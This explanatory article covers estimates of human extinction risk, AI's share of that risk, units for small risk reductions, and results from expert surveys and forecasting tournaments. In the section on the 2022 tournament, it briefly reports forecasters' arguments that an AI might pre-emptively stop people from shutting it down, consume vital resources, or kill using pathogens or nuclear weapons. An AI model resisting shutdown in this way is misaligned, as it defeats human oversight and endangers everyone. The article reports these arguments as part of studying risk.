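# AI's share of total extinction risk, and how small reductions in that risk are expressed and converted into lives

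## Extinction probabilities and the units used for small changes

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out by a stated date. Philosophers, forecasters and charitable funders estimate that probability, the part of it that comes from artificial intelligence (AI), and how far a project or policy would lower it. The estimated reductions tend to be tiny. For example, someone might claim that a research project lowers extinction risk by 0.01%. Nobody can use that claim without knowing which outcome counts, by what date, how high the risk was to begin with, and whether the 0.01% is a drop in percentage points or a fraction of the original risk. Depending on these details, the claim could describe a modest achievement or the end of all extinction risk for several years.

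### Which outcome

Forecasters need a rule for what counts as extinction, and any such rule is partly arbitrary. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

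Defining extinction by a head count suits forecasters, but it doesn't quite capture what philosophers worry about. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) pointed out that our descendants might evolve into another species, or other intelligent and sentient successors might replace us, without any disaster. Greaves therefore defines the extinction that matters as the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". A world with flourishing successors but no humans would count as extinction under the tournament's definition but not under hers.

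Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defined an existential risk as a threat of premature extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. Besides extinction, he listed permanent stagnation (humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had), flawed realisation (humanity reaches that technology, but in a dismal and irreparable way) and subsequent ruination (humanity reaches it with good prospects but later loses them permanently). Greaves's more concrete examples are a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level forever, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

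"Existential catastrophe" is a wider term than "extinction" and covers more of what people fear, but it is very hard to check whether one has happened. Greaves noted that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether it was permanent, and so, on one natural definition, could not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened. Survivors are easier to count, which is probably one reason forecasting questions use head counts. Authors do not always distinguish the two terms. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, discussed only existential risks that bear on extinction and used the words interchangeably.

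Global catastrophe has no single definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh cited one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people today). In the forecasting studies, the term means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

Risk estimates depend heavily on which of these outcomes is being forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of between five and six. For 2030, the same two forecasts were 0.01% and 0.0001%, a ratio of one hundred, so no fixed ratio converts one outcome into the other. Estimates are much higher for less severe outcomes. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62%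 chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

### By what date

The probability of extinction is one if no time limit is given. As Greaves observed, humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Eventual extinction isn't a catastrophe in any sense that matters for a decision, so people want to know the chance of extinction happening early.

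Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the end date of the forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so the last figure is 3,800 times the first. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 also gave higher probabilities of global catastrophe for later dates. In the slow-progress case, their medians were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.

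A probability with a date also has to specify which event must happen by that date. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained that he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, and not to the time when people die. With an asteroid, that would be the last moment at which a deflection programme or a store of food could still have helped. Climate change that passed such a point in this century would count towards this century's risk even if the collapse came a few hundred years later. For related reasons, Hadshar warned against comparing Ord's figures directly with those of the tournament, since Ord's run to 2120 and cover more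 outcomes than extinction.

### Absolute and relative reductions

Suppose that a policy lowers the risk of extinction by 2100 from 3% to 2%. The absolute reduction is the amount that comes off the risk, here one percentage point. The relative reduction is the fraction of the starting risk that disappears, here one third. The two are connected by a simple rule:

absolute reduction = relative reduction × starting risk

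Cutting extinction risk by one third lowers it by 1 percentage point if it starts at 3%, but by only 0.01 percentage points if it starts at 0.03%. When the risk is 3%, "a 1% reduction" could mean a drop to 2% or a drop of one hundredth of the 3%, to 2.97%. Careful writers say "percentage point" when they mean the larger change.

The project's 0.01% reduction in extinction risk could be absolute or relative. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1% by 2100, 0.3% by 2050 and 0.01% by 2030. If the 0.01% is absolute, the project removes one hundredth of the risk up to 2100, or one thirtieth of the risk up to 2050. It would have to remove all of the risk up to 2030, which no research project will do. If the 0.01% is relative, the project lowers the risk up to 2100 by one ten-thousandth of 1%, which is one in a million. The ratio of the absolute reduction to the relative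 one is one divided by the starting risk, so it is 100 at a starting risk of 1% and 6 at a starting risk of 1 in 6. Confusing the two therefore causes the largest errors for people who think the risk is low.

The starting risk depends on how much effort to reduce it is already assumed. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 1 in 6 figure allows for the efforts he expects humanity to make, and that it would be about 1 in 3 if people carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. Anyone estimating how much a project reduces the risk has to say which assumption they start from. If the starting figure already assumes that this kind of safety work will go ahead, subtracting the project's effect counts the same work twice.

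### The units

Percentages become awkward once a change is this small, since readers have to count zeros. Writers on extinction risk therefore use several smaller units.

| Unit | As a percentage | Power of ten | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage point | 1% | 10⁻² | 1 in 100 |
| Basis point | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Microdoom | 0.0001% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 0.000001% | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000,000 |

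Surveys and forecasting tournaments mostly report percentages, because they ask about the whole risk. The basis point comes from finance, where it measures changes in interest rates. Funders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, find the unit useful for large programmes. They debate how many dollars a one-basis-point cut in existential risk is worth.

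A basis point is usually too large a unit for the effect of one person's career or one modest grant, so people measure these in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. Part of the unit's appeal is that two people can disagree widely about how many humans will ever live and still agree that a project averts ten microdooms. They do have to agree on the period, since a reduction in this century's risk is a different quantity from a reduction in the risk for all time. Unlike the other units, the microdoom also has an outcome built into its definition. Anyone using basis points has to specify whether they refer to extinction, existential catastrophe or something milder.

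Bostrom's unit is one millionth of a percentage point, which is easy to misread as one millionth, a figure a hundred times larger. He picked a reduction that sounds negligible to argue that, given how many people could live in the future, even this would outweigh saving a million lives. He did not derive it from any proposed project. In the same passage he also used one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. These figures illustrate an argument about value and are not evidence that anyone can bring about or detect a change of that size.

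Ord gives his estimates in the form "1 in X", which works well for a list that runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion but makes differences hard to compare. Going from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7 lowers the risk by about 2.4 percentage points, while going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,001 lowers it by almost exactly one in a million, yet X rises by one in both cases. X also grows as the risk shrinks, contrary to the usual advice that larger numbers should stand for larger risks.

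### The micromort

The microdoom takes its name and size from the older micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death for one person. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, proposed the micromort in the 1970s by one account and in 1980 according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010) explained in *Understanding uncertainty* that the unit is attractive because it turns small risks into whole numbers that people can easily compare. A general anaesthetic kills about 1 patient in 100,000, a risk of 10 micromorts, and running a marathon carries a risk of 7.

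Spiegelhalter and Pearson also related the micromort to everyday risk. In 2008, about 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales died from accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes. Dividing 18,000 by 54 million and then by 365 days gives roughly one micromort per person per day. A micromort is also about the risk of throwing 20 coins and dying if they all land heads, a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

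Risks small enough to be expressed in these units can also be added together with little error. If two independent dangers have probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one of them kills is p + q − pq. The pq term is a negligible one ten-thousandth of a micromort for two risks of 10 micromorts each, but it is one percentage point for two risks of 10%.

Spiegelhalter and Pearson stressed that a micromort means nothing without a unit of exposure, such as an operation, a night in hospital or a hundred miles. For extinction, the unit of exposure is the stated period. A microdoom is the same size as a micromort, but it isn't based on the same kind of data. Statisticians calculate micromorts by counting deaths among large numbers of people who did the same thing, and there is no comparable record of human extinctions. The deaths are also distributed differently. If 8 billion people each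 took on a separate micromort, about 8,000 of them would die. With one microdoom of extinction risk, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody dies from it.

### Orders of magnitude

With so little data, many authors claim only to get the order of magnitude right. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are two orders apart. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a book on these risks and describe them only in words, since a "serious" risk might be one in a million or something far higher. He offered the numbers as his own judgement and did not expect his pages on each risk to compel readers to accept them. His case also doesn't need much precision, since he argued in the book that someone who put the risk from AI at 1 in 100, a tenth of his own figure, would still have to treat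 it as a global priority.

In the caption to his table, Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A reader replying to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), a commentary by a researcher who signs as MichaelA, worked out that the 3 comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten. On a scale where each step multiplies by ten, the point halfway between two steps is a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten, from each. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore covers anything from about 1 in 3,160 to 1 in 316.

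MichaelA doubted, with some reason, that even this much precision was warranted. Estimates of asteroid risk draw on a record of impacts and well-tested models, which most of the other risks lack. The possible errors are also lopsided, because a risk estimated at 1 in 10 could be a hundred or a thousand times lower but not a hundred times higher. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI is 26 times smaller than Ord's 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe from AI, and the different outcomes and dates may not explain the whole gap.

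Even an uncertainty of a factor of 3 either way around Ord's total of 1 in 6 gives a range from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2. That range is more than 4,400 basis points wide, which is far more than the reductions at issue. Nobody could detect an effect of one basis point by estimating the total risk with and without the project and subtracting, so the estimate of the change has to come from reasoning about the project itself.

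## What surveys and forecasting tournaments say about AI and total extinction risk

Most published figures for extinction risk come from asking people for their estimates. Researchers have asked AI scientists, superforecasters and people who work on existential risk full time, and typical answers range from well under 1% to about 25%. Much of that variation reflects who answered and which outcome they had in mind.

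### Surveys from 2026

The latest survey to cover the risk from AI and from all causes combined is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute launched the panel in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and it also surveys roughly 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the ninth wave, it asked for the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause and the chance of one caused directly by AI, where a global catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

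Respondents gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median probability of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

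These aren't extinction probabilities, since a catastrophe that only just met the 10% threshold would leave more than 7 billion survivors. The LEAP experts would probably consider extinction several times less likely than a catastrophe that met the threshold, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did. Some of the experts doubted that a catastrophe would reach even the threshold, because they expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. The figures are also conditional, so combining them into a single number requires an estimate of how likely each scenario is.

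The panel may be too cautious about the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's early forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying superintelligence was imminent. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a wave from late 2025, reports that AI's benchmark results had already outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. This is a reason to give the rapid-progress figures more weight than the panel's timelines suggest.

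Estimates are far higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, counted at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing one within five years under business as usual. This is compatible with the LEAP experts' estimate of at most 1% by 2030, because the LEAP threshold was higher.

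People who work on existential risk give the highest estimates. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

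The organisers did not ask about AI separately, so the 25% covers every cause. It also includes outcomes in which everybody survives. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction was hard to bring about, and expected it mostly from indirect effects such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The median respondent's estimate for extinction alone is therefore at most 25%, and may be much lower.

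The attendees were also a selected group, as the organisers acknowledged. People who think the danger is small rarely work on preventing it. Any audience that chooses to attend an event can be skewed in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 report on an event at Harvard University, gives a mean of 50.5% for the audience's beliefs before the discussion. AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% on a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space.

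Individual researchers at AI companies have also given high estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the autumn of that year. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These researchers know the technology well, but they aren't a representative sample, and their estimates differ in the periods and conditions they cover, so the figures can't be averaged into an industry view.

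### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The largest group to have given probabilities is the 2,778 researchers who answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts in the autumn of 2023. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences, and roughly one in seven replied. One version of the key question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

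This version had no end date, so the 5% covers all of the future. The survey used four slightly different versions of the question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the survey's finding that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so a large share saw considerable danger even though the median was 5%.

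Critics doubt that the people who replied were typical. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. If other sceptics did the same, the median is too high. AI Impacts defended the survey by pointing out that several versions of the question had produced similar answers. That is good evidence that the wording of one question didn't drive the result, but it doesn't show what the 17,000 or so researchers who didn't reply think.

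Researchers can also give disaster a 5% chance and still worry more about other things. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey in which over 4,000 AI researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not their main worry. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because someone who expects widespread fraud and puts extinction at 5% may well name fraud. The later survey does show that researchers gave the 5% figure because they were asked for one, and that few would have raised the subject themselves.

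*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest.

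The agreement among the models is weak evidence about the risk. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thought the answers were unlikely to be independent judgements. The models were probably trained on the surveys, or on articles about them, so treating their answers as 241 further opinions would count the same human opinions many times.

### The 2022 tournament

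The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, remains the most careful attempt to collect extinction forecasts from people with different backgrounds. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among the participants. Hadshar reverses these numbers, which must be a mistake, since her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers awarded prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

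The median expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% from all causes and 3% from AI, while the median superforecaster put them at 1% and 0.38%. The experts' 3% comes from only 29 AI experts, whereas their 6% includes specialists in other risks, so dividing 3% by 6% doesn't give any one person's estimate of AI's share.

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people by comparing their forecasts with what happened. That isn't yet possible for a question about 2100, and if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted the median forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. For example, someone who thought the risk was 2% might guess that the superforecasters' median would be 0.5% and the experts' 4%. The organisers could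 compare those two guesses with the actual medians as soon as the tournament closed, and the closest guessers got the best scores.

The method rests on the hope that people who are good at judging what careful forecasters will say are also good at judging the world. There is some evidence that high reciprocal scores go with accuracy on short-range questions, but none for forecasts that reach decades ahead. An error that everyone shares also goes unpunished. The choice matters, because the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction from AI:

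| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 5 | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

Someone who trusts the scoring should therefore lower the experts' 3% to roughly 0.24%, though five people are a small basis for such a big change. Hadshar also pointed out that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may have known what their friends would say.

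Participants disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to pursue them, and that humans would fight back. The more worried participants listed many possible methods, including engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and argued that an AI would have to succeed only once. They also argued that an AI might act first to stop people from shutting it down, or use up resources that humans need to survive.

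The two groups also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the later question did not specify AI as the cause. Even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'.

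Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. They wrote that this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. Consistent with this second explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

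The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The study shows how widely informed people can disagree, but it provides little evidence of how common either view is, because the organisers picked people from opposite ends of the debate.

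Superforecasters took AI risk seriously despite their low estimates. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Whether AI risk deserves more money depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone, how much people already spend on reducing that risk, and how much another dollar would help.

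### How far apart the answers were, and how to combine them

A median hides how much the forecasters disagreed. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed the individual answers to the tournament's extinction questions. Seven of the 163 forecasts for AI were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Grilo left them out, on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposed that these people just meant that the risk was astronomically low. He reported the rest as annual risks. Converting them back to the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100 gives approximately these figures:

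| Non-zero forecasts, to 2100 | Extinction from AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Geometric mean | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Median | 1% | 2.2% |
| Mean | 9% | 12% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 49% |

For AI, the 5th percentile is about one in a million and the 95th is more than a third. The conversion from annual risks is exact for individual forecasts but slightly overstates both kinds of mean.

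The three averages in the middle differ because they treat extreme answers differently. If five forecasters put the risk at one in a million, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is the middle answer, 1%. The mean adds the answers and divides by five, which gives 9.2%, most of which comes from the 40% answer. The geometric mean multiplies the five probabilities and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.29%. If the lowest answer were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the median would stay the same and the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.07%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

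Which average to use depends on what it is for. The mean is right for someone who wants the overall chance of extinction and thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be correct. A one-in-five chance that the risk is 40%, for example, adds 8 percentage points to the overall chance. The median is safer if a few people may have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. The geometric mean suits people who think forecasts tend to be too high or too low by some factor, but extremely low forecasts have a lot of influence on it.

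The choice of how to average changes the tournament's estimate for AI by a factor of about 20, and it also changes AI's apparent share of the total. But the 95th percentile is almost 400,000 times the 5th, so whom to believe matters far more than how to average. Other groups' estimates are similarly skewed. In July 2019, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus of the probability that no humans would be alive in 2100 was 1%, and the mean was 8%, according to Aird's (2020) database of such estimates.

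### Checking the forecasters' accuracy in 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public.

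Superforecasters and experts tied overall, but experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, especially experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

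The results on AI are some evidence that superforecasters expected advanced AI too late, which would make their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk from AI too low. Their estimate rose to about 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, which suggests how much to adjust it. But their errors on benchmark scores are no evidence that the experts were right about the other half of the dispute, which is whether an advanced AI would try to kill everyone and could succeed.

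The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about the long run were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which favors such rules. A rule of no change would also have correctly predicted human survival in every year so far, and would be wrong only in the year of an extinction.

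The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. This is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one person's number on questions of this kind. It is a weaker reason to do so on questions about extinction, because taking a median cancels out individual errors but not shared ones.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to show which forecasts were better. A forecaster who gave a 3% risk of extinction would have put 97% on the correct outcome, and one who gave 0.38% would have put 99.62% on it, a ratio of only 1.03. Questions that resolve sooner are more useful. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the outcome will at least show which group was closer on timing.

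### Earlier estimates

Before the tournament, the best-known estimates were Ord's 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI and 1 in 6 chance from all causes. The safety leaders' median estimate in 2026, for a similarly broad outcome, was higher than Ord's 1 in 6.

James Fodor published a reply to Ord in 2020 with a far lower estimate for AI. Hadshar lists it as 0.0005% by 2120, but Aird's database has 0.05%. As a fraction, 0.05% is 0.0005, so someone may have added a percent sign to the fraction by mistake. Fodor's estimate is 200 times smaller than Ord's if 0.05% is correct, and 20,000 times smaller if 0.0005% is. He considered only unaligned AI, leaving out misuse by people, and warned that his numbers "should not be taken very seriously". He argued partly from AI researchers' poor record of prediction, including their inflated hopes in the 1950s and 1960s. The forecasters of 2022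 also predicted badly, but they underestimated progress.

The oldest of these surveys dates from 2008, when participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were 5% for superintelligent AI and 19% for all causes. The 5% figure has recurred since, including in a 2017 survey of AI experts about "extremely bad" outcomes and in the one from 2023. This repetition does not confirm the figure, because the questions differed. Aird also warned that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's estimates. Some had little confidence in their own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2019 that failure to align AI lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, but he called this "kind of a random number".

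The people at the Oxford conference gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology 5%, the same as AI. Twelve years later, Ord included nanotechnology in a group of "other anthropogenic risks" and gave the whole group 1 in 50.

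## What it means for AI to be a share of total extinction risk

The participants at the 2008 Oxford conference put the risk of extinction at 5% from AI and 19% from all causes, so AI made up about a quarter of the danger they saw. This fraction is the AI share:

AI share = probability of extinction caused by AI ÷ probability of extinction from all causes

Both probabilities have to cover the same outcome and the same period. Later estimates give AI a larger share:

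| Source | Outcome and date | From AI | From all causes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress (2026) | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 16.7% | 60% |
| Tournament experts (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |
| Oxford conference (2008) | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 19% | 26% |

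People disagree much less about AI's share of the total risk than about the size of the risk. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 26 times the superforecasters', but the share he attributes to AI is only 1.6 times theirs, because he also estimated far higher risks from other dangers. AI's share can be large even if the risk is tiny, since AI could make up 60% of a total risk of one in a million.

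AI's share also depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count. The superforecasters put the total risk of global catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05%, with AI at 2.13% (24% of the total) and nuclear weapons at 4% (44%). Their medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. If the LEAP experts also think AI catastrophes are more likely than others to end in extinction, they would put AI's share of extinction risk above the 67% they gave it for catastrophe.

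Forecasters can also estimate the share directly. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. In a snapshot of answers from 384 forecasters, the community prediction was 30%, with a range from 10% to 66.6%.

### Dividing one median by another

Ord's 60% is one person's AI risk divided by the same person's total risk. The tournament and conference shares divide one group median by another, which can give a very different answer from the typical member's own share. Suppose three forecasters give these figures:

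| Forecaster | From AI | From all causes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.125% | 80% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Dividing the median AI risk (1%) by the median total risk (5%) gives a share of 20%. But two of the three forecasters put the share at 80%, so the median share is 80%.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in the 2026 panel by calculating each respondent's share and then taking the median. The result for rapid progress was 67%, which is also what dividing 10% by 15% gives. That shortcut is less reliable for the tournament experts, because the 3% comes only from AI specialists, whose own estimates of total risk may have been higher or lower than 6%.

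AI's share also depends on the type of average used. In Grilo's figures for the tournament, which leave out forecasts of zero, the share is about 36% using geometric means, 45% using medians and 75% using ordinary means. A few very worried people dominate the ordinary means, but these means have the advantage that if each forecaster's risks from individual causes add up to that forecaster's total, the group's means add up as well.

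### Risk without a named cause

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from natural and engineered pathogens, and 0.0043% from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. These add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. AI therefore accounts for 38% of the total risk and 81% of the risk they assigned to specific causes.

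Some of the gap comes from how the organisers collected the numbers. As Hadshar explained, they asked about the total in a separate question. They also left pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about pathogens in a single-round survey afterwards.

Medians can also create a gap between the total risk and the sum of its causes, even when each forecaster's own estimates add up. Suppose three people each put the total risk at 1%. One gives 0.9% to AI, another gives 0.9% to nuclear war and the third gives 0.9% to pandemics, and each splits the remaining 0.1% equally between the other two causes. The median for every cause is 0.05%, so the medians add up to only 0.15%, while the median total is 1%.

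But some of the missing risk may be real. The superforecasters' named causes cover 88% of their total for global catastrophe but leave a much larger gap for extinction. They may have thought that extinction would probably come from something that wasn't on the list.

Ord estimated unforeseen human-made risks separately, putting their chance of causing existential catastrophe at 1 in 30, a fifth of his total. A reader of *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* found this too high, arguing that if unknown dangers were that likely to destroy humanity, smaller disasters of the same kind should already have happened. Others replied that technologies nobody has built yet have no accident record, and that some dangers have no small version. For example, a physics experiment that ignited the atmosphere would be unlikely to stop after killing a tenth of humanity. These replies explain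 why the absence of smaller disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low, but they give no reason to prefer an estimate of 1 in 30 to one of 1 in 300.

The gap is smaller in Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, where the medians for separate causes add up to 17.6%, close to the total of 19%. However, the list counts nuclear wars twice, once under all wars and once in their own entry. Without the second entry, the sum is 16.6%, and AI's share of it is 30%. Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend the list to be complete, and participants suggested additions such as a totalitarian world government and climate disasters.

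### How the share changes with the date and the pace of progress

In the superforecasters' estimates, AI accounts for 1% of the extinction risk up to 2030, 10% up to 2050 and 38% up to 2100. They considered extinction from nuclear weapons by 2030 ten times as likely as extinction from AI. Because the estimates are cumulative, the 38% understates AI's share of the risk after 2050. Total risk rises by 0.7 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, and AI accounts for 0.35 points, or half, of that rise.

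The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so the shares for the earlier dates are probably too low. If advanced AI arrives sooner than the forecasters expected, some of the risk they assigned to the second half of the century belongs in the first.

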